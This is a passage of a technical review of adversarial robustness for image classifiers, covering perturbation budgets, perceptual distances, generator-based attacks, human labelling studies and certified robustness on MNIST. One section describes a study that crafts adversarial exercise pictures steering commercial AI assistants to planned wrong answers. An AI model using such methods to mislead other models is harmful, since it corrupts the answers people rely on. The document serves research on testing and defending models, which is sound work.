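Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested how well LPIPS distance matches what people notice. Participants saw an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. Participants called identical pairs, included as a control, different only 4.1% of the time. The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated strongly with its average LPIPS distance (r = 0.94). This supports using LPIPS, as they did, to set equally noticeable budgets for different kinds of attack. It is weaker evidence about any single picture, because the correlation is between averages.

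They then trained models against attacks limited by LPIPS instead of a norm. On 100 ImageNet classes, their best model withstood all five test attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, recolouring, slight bending and changes to JPEG compression) on 32.5% of pictures, although it had trained on none of them. The best model trained with a norm limit did so on 12.3%. The training took little longer than ordinary adversarial training because it used a simplified attack that sometimes exceeds the limit. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, against 89.1% for a normally trained model. Under the strongest attack within the LPIPS limit, no model's accuracy was above 2.4%.

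LPIPS is computed by a neural network and has that network's weaknesses. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that all neural perceptual distances are open to adversarial attack. An attacker might therefore find a change that is obvious to people but small according to LPIPS.

Even a limit based on a perfect measure of what people notice would be too tight for testing whether labels survive. Laidlaw and colleagues set out to approximate what people can notice, and they accept that a visible sticker can fall outside their limit while leaving the true class unchanged. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people detect changes of 8/255 much more readily than smaller ones, and suggests that such changes are too noticeable to count as truly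 successful attacks. Their visibility is a reason to lower the budget only if the attacker has to stay hidden.

### Fitting the limit to each picture

Since ε*(x) varies from picture to picture, a single budget will be too large for some and needlessly small for others. In practice, researchers adjust it by dataset at most. *SORA* (2026) uses 3/255 for greyscale pictures of tissue, to avoid accidentally changing the true label, and 8/255 for its other datasets, following earlier work. Sharif and colleagues considered a separate limit for every picture but noted that without a principled automatic method, people would have to help set each one. Adjusting the limit's size for each picture would also solve only part of the problem, because the dilemma of Tramèr and colleagues arises even for a single picture with its own ε*(x). The limit also needs a different shape, one that allows large changes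 in harmless directions and only small changes in harmful ones.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, called projected displacement. A direction u is unsafe for picture x if moving far enough along it changes the label. Write g(x, u) for the distance one can move before that happens, and ⟨δ, u⟩ for how far a perturbation δ moves the picture in direction u. The threat from δ is then

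d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

If the label changes after 10 units in some direction, the measure assigns a threat of at least 0.5 to a perturbation that moves the image 5 units that way. A perturbation of size 50 at right angles to every unsafe direction has a threat of zero. In one example, noise, blur and a change of saturation each alter a photograph of a rose hip by 240/255 in ℓ∞ and leave it recognisable, while another change of the same size turns it into an image of a different class. The measure assigns this last change the highest threat of the four.

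The exact formula requires the oracle, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training pictures of other classes. This needs no extra network, and existing attacks such as AutoAttack can search within the resulting limit. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on the training pictures. The direction from a goldfinch photograph to a training photograph of a pineapple reflects differences across the whole scene, so the change made by pasting a small pineapple over the bird may align poorly with that direction and receive too low a threat.

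*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) also shapes the limit around each picture, but for certification, which means proving that a classifier's answer cannot change within a region around the picture. It builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the certified region, which is normally a ball. Niazi and colleagues find the picture's 500 nearest neighbours in the data and add more noise in the directions in which those neighbours vary most, which makes the region an ellipsoid and requires no retraining. On 100 photographs of faces, with the noise setting at 0.5, a smile detector had a certified accuracy of 92% with the ellipsoid and 45% with the ball. However, the same setting produces different amounts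 of noise under the two methods, so the regions are not of equal size.

The method picks neighbours by pixel distance without using their labels, so the neighbours of a smiling face can include faces that aren't smiling. The ellipsoid may then stretch in the direction that removes the smile, and the certified answer would be wrong for images in it that no longer show a smile.

### Limiting changes of meaning

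Another approach limits changes to an image generator's input instead of to the pixels. A generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture, and small changes to the code tend to produce meaningful edits such as an older face or a turned head. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use this approach to attack face recognition. They find a latent code that reproduces the photograph, then search for a change to the code, of ℓ2 size at most β, that makes the recognition system identify the face as a different person. They want β to be large enough for the attack to work but small enough that people still recognise the face.

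The attack takes more computation than changing pixels because each photograph needs its own latent code and some fine-tuning of the generator. It still runs about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this type. The definition of β does not require the identity or the class to stay the same. Stutz and colleagues found that a search through a generator trained on all classes can cross from one class to another even with a reduced budget.

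An attack through a generator may also succeed because of faint pixel noise rather than its visible edits. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate succeeds much less often after JPEG compression, which removes faint noise but keeps visible edits. They conclude that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible noise to its edits, and warn that a model trained on its output may learn to resist the noise instead of the edits.

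Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, give up the single starting picture altogether. They describe a concept, such as one particular corgi, by a probability distribution over pictures of it, and draw new pictures from

p(adversarial picture) ∝ p(picture given the concept) × p(picture favoured by the target label)

The first factor comes from a generator trained on about 30 pictures of the corgi, so the dog may appear in a new pose or place without penalty. With an ordinary distance, this factor would instead be largest at the original picture and shrink as the distance grew. The second factor is larger for pictures that the attacked network assigns to a wrong class chosen by the attacker. Preparing one concept takes about 20 minutes to create extra pictures and 8 hours to train the generator on a high-end H100 processor. Each adversarial picture then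 takes 75 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for DiffAttack, a rival method.

To test whether the concept survived, Zhang and colleagues hired five annotators to judge whether two pictures shown side by side were of the "same item". The instructions were to answer yes if the overall shape roughly matched, to ignore added or missing accessories, and to answer no if a clear colour difference affected recognition. The test used 780 pictures from each attack, covering 26 concepts and 30 target classes. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with NCF, which recolours pictures; ACA and DiffAttack, which edit them inside a generator; and ProbAttack, which uses the same formula as their attack but with a single original picture. They also computed similarity scores automatically with CLIP, a network that represents pictures by their content.

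| Attack | "Same item" score (0 to 1) | CLIP similarity | Fooled the attacked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, cautious choice of pictures | 0.9654 | 0.8283 | 97.82% |
| Concept-based, aggressive choice | 0.8808 | 0.8043 | 97.82% |
| ProbAttack | 0.8041 | 0.8581 | 59.23% |
| DiffAttack | 0.7577 | 0.8093 | 84.23% |
| ACA | 0.2808 | 0.7861 | 6.03% |
| NCF | 0.1859 | 0.8728 | 1.15% |

The new attack kept the item recognisable more often than its rivals did, and it also fooled the network more often. But the annotators judged whether two pictures showed the same item, instead of labelling one picture without a reference. The rule about colour counts against NCF, because a recoloured teapot may be a different item to an annotator and still plainly a teapot. NCF also has the highest CLIP similarity and the lowest score from people, so a tester who had relied on CLIP would have picked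 the attack that people rejected most often.

### Choosing a limit

No formula sets the right limit, but these studies suggest a workable procedure:

1. Decide what has to survive the change, such as the class, the identity of a face or the fact that nobody notices anything. Each calls for a different limit.
2. List some changes the model should ignore and some it should respond to, and measure both with the proposed distance. If replacing the object comes out smaller than faint noise, try another distance.
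3. Calculate a ceiling from the data. If two pictures with different labels are a distance D apart, a budget of D/2 lets both reach the midpoint, and no model can give the midpoint both labels. For Goodfellow's 7 and 9, this rules out any ℓ2 budget above about 1.6.
4. Search below the ceiling for the smallest changes that alter the label, using edits designed to mislead people as well as ordinary attacks.
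5. Ask people who haven't seen the originals to label the results at several budgets, and choose one at which they do about as well as on unaltered pictures.
6. Test harmless changes that the limit leaves out, such as small rotations, separately.

A limit is too loose if changes within it stop people from giving the original label, or if a robust model keeps its answer on pictures that people have relabelled. A ceiling on human accuracy is another sign. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked within 8/255, because some of the pictures no longer match their original labels. Their projections of accuracy for ever larger models level off at about the same figure.

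A limit is too tight if people can label images changed as much as it allows as easily as the originals, or if a model that performs well within the limit fails on harmless changes just outside it. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model trained with a limit of 8/255 kept 49.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but only 4.8% against attacks that bend the image slightly.

The budget of 8/255 therefore allows some changes that alter the label and excludes others, such as bending the image, that preserve it. Lowering the budget would remove more of the invalid pictures but still exclude bending. Raising it enough to include bending would allow many more changes that alter the label. A tester who keeps this budget needs people to check the labels of pictures within it and a separate test for changes outside it.

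## Asking people whether the label survived

A perturbation budget can't guarantee that a picture keeps its label, so somebody has to look at the changed pictures. What they report depends heavily on how the tester sets up the study. The decisions, in order, are:

1. Choose the question. To find out whether the label survived, ask what the picture shows.
2. Show each changed picture without its original and without a time limit. People who have seen the original already know the old label.
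3. Mix in unchanged pictures as controls. People mislabel some of those too, and only the extra errors on changed pictures come from the change.
4. Set the agreement rule, which states how many people must give the same label before it counts and what happens when too few do.
5. Screen participants for whether they can do the task and are paying attention.
6. Fix the number of pictures and people in advance. A tester who stops collecting answers once the result looks good may only have been lucky.
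7. Report the uncertainty along with the percentage.

### What to ask

Researchers have asked people "What is this?", "Are these the same item?" and "Has this been edited?", and people can judge the same picture differently depending on the question. In one example from SCOOTER, the recolouring attack NCF gave a photograph of a green lizard an unrealistic red tint. Anyone can tell that the picture has been edited and that it shows a lizard, but whether it is still the same item is debatable. The label people assign could also change, because the ImageNet class is "green lizard" and they might choose another kind of lizard if the form listed one.

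DiffAttack and ACA, two attacks that edit pictures inside an image generator, rank differently depending on what people are asked. Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged whether two pictures showed the same item, and they scored DiffAttack far above ACA. When Fazlija and colleagues asked other people how modified each picture looked, ACA did better. The two studies used different photographs, but the reversal makes sense because ACA produces practically a new picture, which can look fairly natural while only vaguely resembling the original. Neither study measured whether people would still give the edited picture its original label.

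### Which answers to offer

The list of possible answers can matter more than the wording of the question. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 meaningless-looking patterns that a network confidently classifies as objects, such as a golden blob it labels a bagel, and asked them to guess the network's label. When participants chose between that label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% still beat chance. When the researchers instead asked "What is this?", 90% beat chance.

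Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people rarely agreed with the network, despite these percentages. With 48 labels and 48 patterns, a person who guesses at random will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. This method would count about 45% of people guessing at random as agreeing with the network. The average participant matched it on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 matched it on half or more.

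Dujmović and colleagues then varied the labels people could choose from. One of the patterns is a fluorescent orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to guess when the other three labels are random, but much harder when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", because those objects can all contain a glowing orange curve too. Random guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random and 28.5% when the researchers had chosen them to share a visible feature.

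Agreement also depended on which pattern people saw. For each of the ten classes, the researchers had five patterns that the network classified with equal confidence, and a separate group of people picked the best and worst likeness of each class. Agreement was well above chance for the best likenesses and below chance for the worst, even though the other labels were random. The researchers also generated new patterns resembling television static, and people could not match any of them to its label better than chance.

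Zhou and Firestone were right that people respond to some of the same features as the network, but these features, mostly colours and simple shapes, seldom identify one class. People in label studies can still recover the original label by elimination. For example, if an attack has left a horse barely recognisable, anyone who can make out four legs and a brown coat will answer "horse" when the other options are "ship", "truck" and "frog". Some of them will answer differently when the other options are "deer", "dog" and "none of these".

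Leaving out the original label biases the result in the other direction. Zhou and Firestone also showed people 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered and asked how the network had classified each one, without letting them choose the original digit. By the same generous count, 89% of participants agreed with the network. But the researchers who created the attack had reported that people still read the altered digits as the originals, so the experiment measured people's second choice, which matched the network's answer only 16% of the time, against 11% by chance. The experiment could have produced this result even if every digit had kept its label.

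A form should include the original label, the labels that people might confuse with it, and "none of these". The last option needs emphasis. In the first experiment by Fazlija and colleagues, many participants failed a colour-vision test because they didn't choose "I don't see a digit" for the one picture that had no digit. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to point out that option.

### The SCOOTER protocol

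SCOOTER is built around the question "Has this been edited?", but most of its protocol would suit a labelling study too. Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. Prolific's filters removed anyone who reported being colour-blind or not fluent in English, without telling people what the requirements were, which gave them no reason to lie. Everyone else faced three sets of checks:

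| Check | Task | Excluded after |
|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Read the digit, if any, in 5 test pictures | 1 error |
| Comprehension | Pick the modified picture in 6 pairs | 2 errors |
| Attention | Respond correctly to 6 special pictures hidden in the main task | 2 errors |

The researchers edited the pictures for the comprehension check by hand, because using an attack would have trained people to spot that attack. Three of the six attention-check pictures were so distorted that no one paying attention could call them real, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular rating. In the first experiment, 128 people accepted the invitation. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension check and 5 the attention check, and another 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which left 74.

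In the main task, each participant saw 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered by one attack, one at a time and in random order, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person received a random selection of both kinds, so a participant would see both versions of only about one photograph on average.

The researchers chose their sample size by resampling instead of a conventional power analysis, which calculates in advance how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. They ran three experiments with 61 to 74 participants each, then had a computer draw 50 million random groups of 50 from each. The average rating of untouched photographs barely varied between groups, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 points, so they settled on 50 people per attack. The most extreme group's average differed from the full sample's by almost 0.2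 points, and they adopted 0.2 as the largest difference that still counts as no practical difference.

This procedure probably makes the average of 50 people look more reliable than it is. Any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share at least 39 members, so their averages will be closer than those of two newly recruited groups. The error is harmless here because the differences the researchers later found were far larger than 0.2.

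### Testing for no difference

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether altered pictures look as real as untouched ones. An ordinary significance test looks for evidence of a difference, and failing to find any proves little, since a small or careless study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is small. Let Δ be the average rating of untouched photographs minus the average rating of altered ones. An attack counts as imperceptible only if one test rules out that Δ is below −0.2 and another rules out that it is above 0.2.

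In the final data, 346 participants gave 17,300 ratings to untouched photographs and the same number to altered ones. SemAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, shifts all the hues and saturations in a picture. cAdv and NCF recolour parts of it, and DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA rework it with an image generator.

| Attack | Fooled the network | Altered pictures, average rating | Untouched photographs, average rating | Δ |
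|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the test. Even AdvPP, the least conspicuous, left a gap more than five times the permitted 0.2, and it fooled the network on only 8.1% of the photographs. The network was a robust model, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network. The researchers later showed 50 more people pictures from a seventh attack, which was designed to work on networks that the attacker cannot inspect. These pictures also averaged −0.52, and only 3.6% of them fooled the network.

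Every study needs its own controls because people rate untouched photographs differently depending on the edited pictures shown with them. Untouched photographs from the same collection of 2,966 averaged 1.03 when shown among NCF's garish pictures and 0.59 among AdvPP's subtler ones. People who have to look hard for edits start to suspect genuine photographs. Comparing AdvPP's pictures with the NCF group's controls would have given a gap of 1.55 instead of 1.11.

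The participants also had more reason to notice edits than most viewers. They had just read a guide to common edits, and they knew that correct ratings would improve their place on a leaderboard. Someone scrolling past the same pictures might miss many of the edits. The group was young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented.

SCOOTER's definition of a successful attack requires the most common human label to stay the same, but the participants never named what a picture showed. Only the original photographs had labels that people had checked, in an earlier relabelling of ImageNet that the researchers used to keep photographs with exactly one ImageNet object. Nobody has established how many of the 6,924 altered pictures kept their labels, so the success rates in the table may include pictures for which the original label was no longer correct. ACA is the most likely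 to have this problem because it tends to draw the main object abstractly.

### Two audits from 2026

Two recent studies checked whether the right answer survived, as a side task in larger projects. In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) built a set of 9,800 multiple-choice questions about videos to test whether AI models keep their correct answers when the video is degraded or misleading text is added. To confirm that the correct answers had not changed, they drew 200 altered videos for each kind of change. Three annotators who didn't know the official answer decided by majority whether each question was still answerable and, if so, which option was correct.

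| Change to the video | Still answerable | Answer kept, if answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 100% | 99.5% |
| Compression | 99.5% | 100% |
| Garbled subtitles | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Adversarial noise | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Misleading captions | 94.0% | 94.5% |

The first column corresponds to the oracle's "no label" answer. The second column overstates how many items survived because it leaves out the unanswerable questions. About 98% of all the videos with adversarial noise were still answerable and kept their answer, compared with about 89% for misleading captions.

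An audit like this makes the main results easier to interpret. On questions about what a video shows, Gemini 3 Flash, the best model Yang and colleagues tested, kept 88.6% of its correct answers under adversarial noise. Invalid items could explain about two points of the 11.4% loss, and most of the rest must be real errors. The researchers don't report how the annotators answered on unaltered videos, so some of the two points may come from questions that were ambiguous before the noise was added.

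In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) used adversarial examples to expose students who copied homework answers from AI assistants. They altered the pictures in exercises so that the assistants would give particular wrong answers. The method is fair only if students can still solve the exercises, and the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. Three annotators compared 300 pairs of original and altered pictures side by side, without knowing which was which, and judged whether both contained the same content needed to answer the question. Of the 900 judgements, 92.8% were "same", 5.2% "unsure" and 2.1% "different".

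Braun and colleagues also report that 97.8% of judgements were "same" when "unsure" answers are excluded, but a picture that leaves people unsure may well have lost something. The side-by-side layout probably raised the figure too, because people recognise a diagram under noise more easily when they can also see the clear version.

A second check avoided this problem. Five researchers with teaching experience each saw one version of every exercise, original or altered, and estimated how likely students were to choose each answer. For the wrong answer that the attack was meant to induce, the estimates averaged 2.75 percentage points higher with the altered picture (90% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.9). This passes an equivalence test with the five-point margin set in advance, but the interval also excludes zero, so the alteration probably did have a small effect. The estimates are also only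 predictions about students, since no students took part.

The two audits' figures, 99.5% for adversarial noise and 97.8% for exercise pictures, are not comparable, partly because the audits used different agreement rules. Suppose that three annotators each independently give a changed picture its original label 90% of the time. The same judgements would give 90% if each were counted separately, as Braun and colleagues did, and 97.2% if the majority decided each picture, as Yang and colleagues did, because at least two annotators would have to make an error before it counted. Requiring all three to give the original label would lower the figure to 72.9%.

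A majority vote among three people suits a quick check for gross damage. To test whether a picture has acquired a new label, it is better to use more people and a stricter rule, such as the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required for altered digits, because two out of three people may make the same guess. The tester should apply the same rule to the controls and report how many pictures had no agreed label.

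### How certain the percentage is

Suppose people give the original label to 190 of 200 changed pictures. The preservation rate is 95%, but another 200 pictures from the same attack would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a proportion p measured on n pictures, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

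where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the top line is 0.9596 ± 0.0317 and the bottom line is 1.0192. The interval is therefore about 91.0% to 97.3%. The attack may have changed the label of almost one picture in ten, or of fewer than one in thirty.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 92.0% to 98.0%, but it is unreliable near 100%. If all 200 pictures keep their label, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the tester had proved that the attack never changes a label. The Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100%, which is how to read the perfect score for random noise in the video audit.

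The sample size n should be the number of pictures, not judgements. If three people label the same 200 pictures, their 600 answers are not independent, because a confusing picture will confuse all three. Treating the roughly 850 decisive judgements of the exercise pictures as independent would give an interval of about 96.6% to 98.6%. Braun and colleagues report a wider interval, 95.3% to 99.0%. This is about what 300 independent judgements would give, and there were 300 picture pairs.

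Controls also add uncertainty. Suppose people correctly label 194 of 200 unchanged pictures, or 97%. The estimated drop in accuracy from the attack is then two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 6. This would not establish that the attack lowers accuracy by less than five points, because the 90% interval used for an equivalence test reaches 5.2.

The same reasoning helps to set the sample size. Braun and colleagues tabulate how many successes it takes to show, with 95% confidence, that a rate is above a given level. They used the table to measure how consistently an assistant gave a wrong answer, but the arithmetic applies to labels too. To show that at least 90% of labels survive, a tester needs 30 out of 30, 96 out of 100 or 188 out of 200. To show that at least 95% survive, the tester needs 60 out of 60, 99 out of 100 or 196 out of 200. So 190 out of 200 supports a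 claim of at least 90% but not at least 95%.

These calculations cannot correct for a leading question or a poor choice of pictures. If the 200 pictures come from an attack designed to fool a network, the interval applies only to that attack, and a different attack within the same perturbation limit may change far more of the labels people assign.

### When a model can replace the raters

Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one SCOOTER study with human participants at about £215, compared with roughly $5 for having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate all 2,966 pictures that an attack could produce. They gave GPT-4o much the same instructions as the participants and showed it one picture at a time. It rated 96% of unaltered photographs as real. It rated between 89% and 95% of the altered pictures from each of SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those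 from AdvPP.

GPT-4o therefore did worst on the attack that people also found hardest, but people gave AdvPP's pictures an average of −0.52, while GPT-4o gave them 0.50. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have concluded that the pictures mostly look real. Because GPT-4o rated these pictures as more real than people did, it is useful for rejecting an attack before spending money on participants. People will very likely agree if GPT-4o finds most of the pictures obviously modified, but the researcher still has to ask them if GPT-4o accepts the pictures.

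Standard image-quality measures did worse. A ranking that combined eight of them put NCF first, although people found its pictures the most obviously edited. The researchers also compared 15 measures with people's ratings of individual pictures. The most consistent measure, TOPIQ, correlated moderately with the ratings for SemAdv (0.46) and hardly at all for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

Models newer than GPT-4o may be better at spotting edits, but a model that judges labels may still be fooled in the same way as the model under test, because the pictures come from attacks designed to make models give wrong answers. The homework study by Braun and colleagues gives recent evidence of this. They made their pictures using six openly available models and then tried them on commercial assistants, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. On one of the study's three sets of questions,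 the assistants failed between 5% and 14% of the exercises that they had solved with the original picture. In almost 94% of these errors, the assistant gave the exact wrong answer that the researchers had planned.

Asking a model several times, or asking several models, doesn't reliably help. A model misled by a picture usually gave the same wrong answer when the researchers repeated the question 30 times. The researchers also assembled an assignment from 20 exercises that had worked well. Nineteen of them steered Claude Opus 4.8 to the planned answer often enough to serve as evidence of copying, and 16 did so for each of the other two models. At least 11 therefore worked on all three, so the three models could have agreed on a wrong label.

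Using a model to judge whether the label survived is safer for changes that weren't aimed at models, such as blur or compression. For adversarial changes, a tester can use a model to extend a human study if people first label a random sample of pictures from the same attack and the model's labels match theirs about as often as theirs match each other's. That sample has to include pictures the model did not flag. With AdvPP, a tester who asked people to check only the pictures GPT-4o flagged would have missed most of GPT-4o's mistakes.

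## Permitted changes that turn one handwritten digit into another

Ordinary attacks do not reliably show how many label changes a perturbation budget allows, so Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) searched for such changes directly in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They looked for small changes to handwritten MNIST digits that would make people read a different digit. The same five researchers extended the work in Tramèr and colleagues (2020), which defines invariance-based examples, in which the correct label changes but the model's answer does not.

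The search does not involve the model under test, so one set of relabelled digits can be used to test many models. This reuse matters because human labels are expensive.

### How the search works

Suppose the starting picture shows an 8. The attack for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, has five steps:

1. Collect the training pictures of every other digit, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
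2. Align them with the 8 by trying rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and size changes of up to 50%. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the researchers' example, this is a 3.
3. Take the difference between the two pictures, marking each pixel that differs by more than half the range from black to white.
4. Group the marked pixels into clusters, so that each cluster is a separate patch of the picture.
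5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates. An image generator trained on digits then scores how plausible each candidate is as a picture of its new class, which spares people from inspecting them all.

In the example, one of the three clusters is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Another candidate also adds pixels to the bottom of the 3, which works but changes more pixels than necessary. Discarding unnecessary changes halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples changed about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels.

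The ℓ∞ attack is simpler. After alignment, it moves every pixel as far towards the target picture as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a background pixel where the new digit needs a stroke rises from 0 to 0.4, and a pixel in an unwanted stroke falls from 1 to 0.6. The new strokes are therefore fainter than what remains of the old ones, so the choice of target matters. For example, the researchers always turned a 1 into a 7 or a 4 because these looked more convincing.

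### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A new label counted only if at least 70% of those who saw the picture agreed on it. The researchers also added digits that one of them had altered by hand, using an editor that kept the changes within the permitted limit.

| Altered digits | Label changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, automated | 21% |
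| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

For 98 of the 100 unaltered control digits, all the evaluators who saw the digit agreed on its label. More than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The alterations therefore caused the changes in label.

At a budget of 0.4, the automated search changed the label less than half as often as a person with an editor did. The hand-made set had only 50 digits, so the 95% interval for its success rate is about 76% to 94%, but even 76% is twice the automated rate. A low success rate for an automated search is therefore weak evidence that a budget is safe.

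Tramèr and colleagues report that, of the 100 pictures from the ℓ0 attack, 55 gained a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no agreed label, which adds up to 107. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100, and 14 label changes for ℓ∞ at 0.3 instead of 21. The higher figures probably include every picture whose most common label was new, whether or not 70% agreed. On either count, the ℓ0 attack changed the label of about half the digits.

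### How robust models answered

The researchers then gave the relabelled digits to several models. The table compares each model's usual robustness score, based on the original labels at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, with how often the model agreed with people on the digits whose label had changed. ABS classifies a digit by comparing it with a learned model of each class, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white.

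| Model | Usual robustness score | Agreement with people after a label change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% |
| ℓ0 Sparse (built to resist ℓ0 changes) | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 1% | 5% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 92% | 0% |

The two models with the highest usual scores never gave the label that people gave. A simple classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues describe shows why. It rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Rounding removes almost any change smaller than 0.5, so the classifier resists ℓ∞ attacks well. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by drawing the extra strokes in grey, rounding removes those strokes too, and the classifier still labels the image a 1.

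The comparison with the ordinary network uses only 21 digits, so 33% is seven digits. The result also depends on which network is used. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended network agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ digits. On the ℓ0 digits, it agreed with them 54% of the time, slightly less often than ABS, while the network in the 2020 paper agreed 80% of the time, well above every robust model.

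Better evidence comes from a more controlled experiment in which Tramèr and colleagues trained one type of network several times, with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the relabelled digits, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended model. The harm also extended to larger changes than the benefit did. A model trained at 0.2 kept the original label on only 6% of digits under an ordinary attack at 0.3, but it was more likely than an undefended model to miss changes of that size that altered the digit itself.

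### A correct proof and a false claim of security

One of the models came with a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method called CROWN-IBP. Part of the method replaces each pixel with the range of values the budget permits. At a budget of 0.4, a pixel of 0.7 becomes the range from 0.3 to 1. The program carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to compute limits on every output score. If the score for the original label stays above every other score even in the worst case, no permitted change can alter the answer. CROWN-IBP combines these quick but loose limits with tighter ones that take more computation.

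For an original picture x with label y, the certificate proves that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

The model that Tramèr and colleagues tested has this guarantee for 87% of MNIST test digits. On their 100 automated examples at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected, but its labels matched the human labels for the altered digits only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made digits, its labels matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

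The proof is still correct, because it concerns only the model's answer and the original label. A claim that the model reads digits accurately under attack requires something else:

f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ within the budget that people can label

Here O(x′) is the label people would give the altered digit. The two statements are equivalent only if O(x′) always equals y, and the human study showed that it doesn't. Where the two labels differ, the certificate guarantees an error. If the hand-made digits are typical, an attacker can change the label people would give to 88% of digits within the budget. The certificate covers 87% of digits, so at least 75% would be in both groups. For each of these, the model would provably misread an altered digit that people can read.

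### Why training data can reward excessive invariance

A model this insensitive to real changes might be expected to do badly on ordinary digits, but it does well on them. Tramèr and colleagues explain how this can happen with a small artificial task. Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
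- x₃, …, x_{d+2} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k

The correct label, O(x) = sign(x₁), depends only on x₁, and no change smaller than 1/2 can alter it. The number k controls how informative the other features are. In the world at large, k is big. With k = 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

Datasets are tidier than real-world data because the people who build them centre and straighten the pictures and discard odd ones. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label about 95% of the time. They also let a small share δ of the dataset's labels be wrong, so that a model cannot learn the oracle's rule trivially.

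Now compare a classifier that uses only x₁ with one that uses only x₂, under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. Leaving aside the few wrong labels, the results are:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy under attack, by original label | Accuracy under attack, by current label |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₁) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| sign(x₂) | about 95% | about 95% | 0% |

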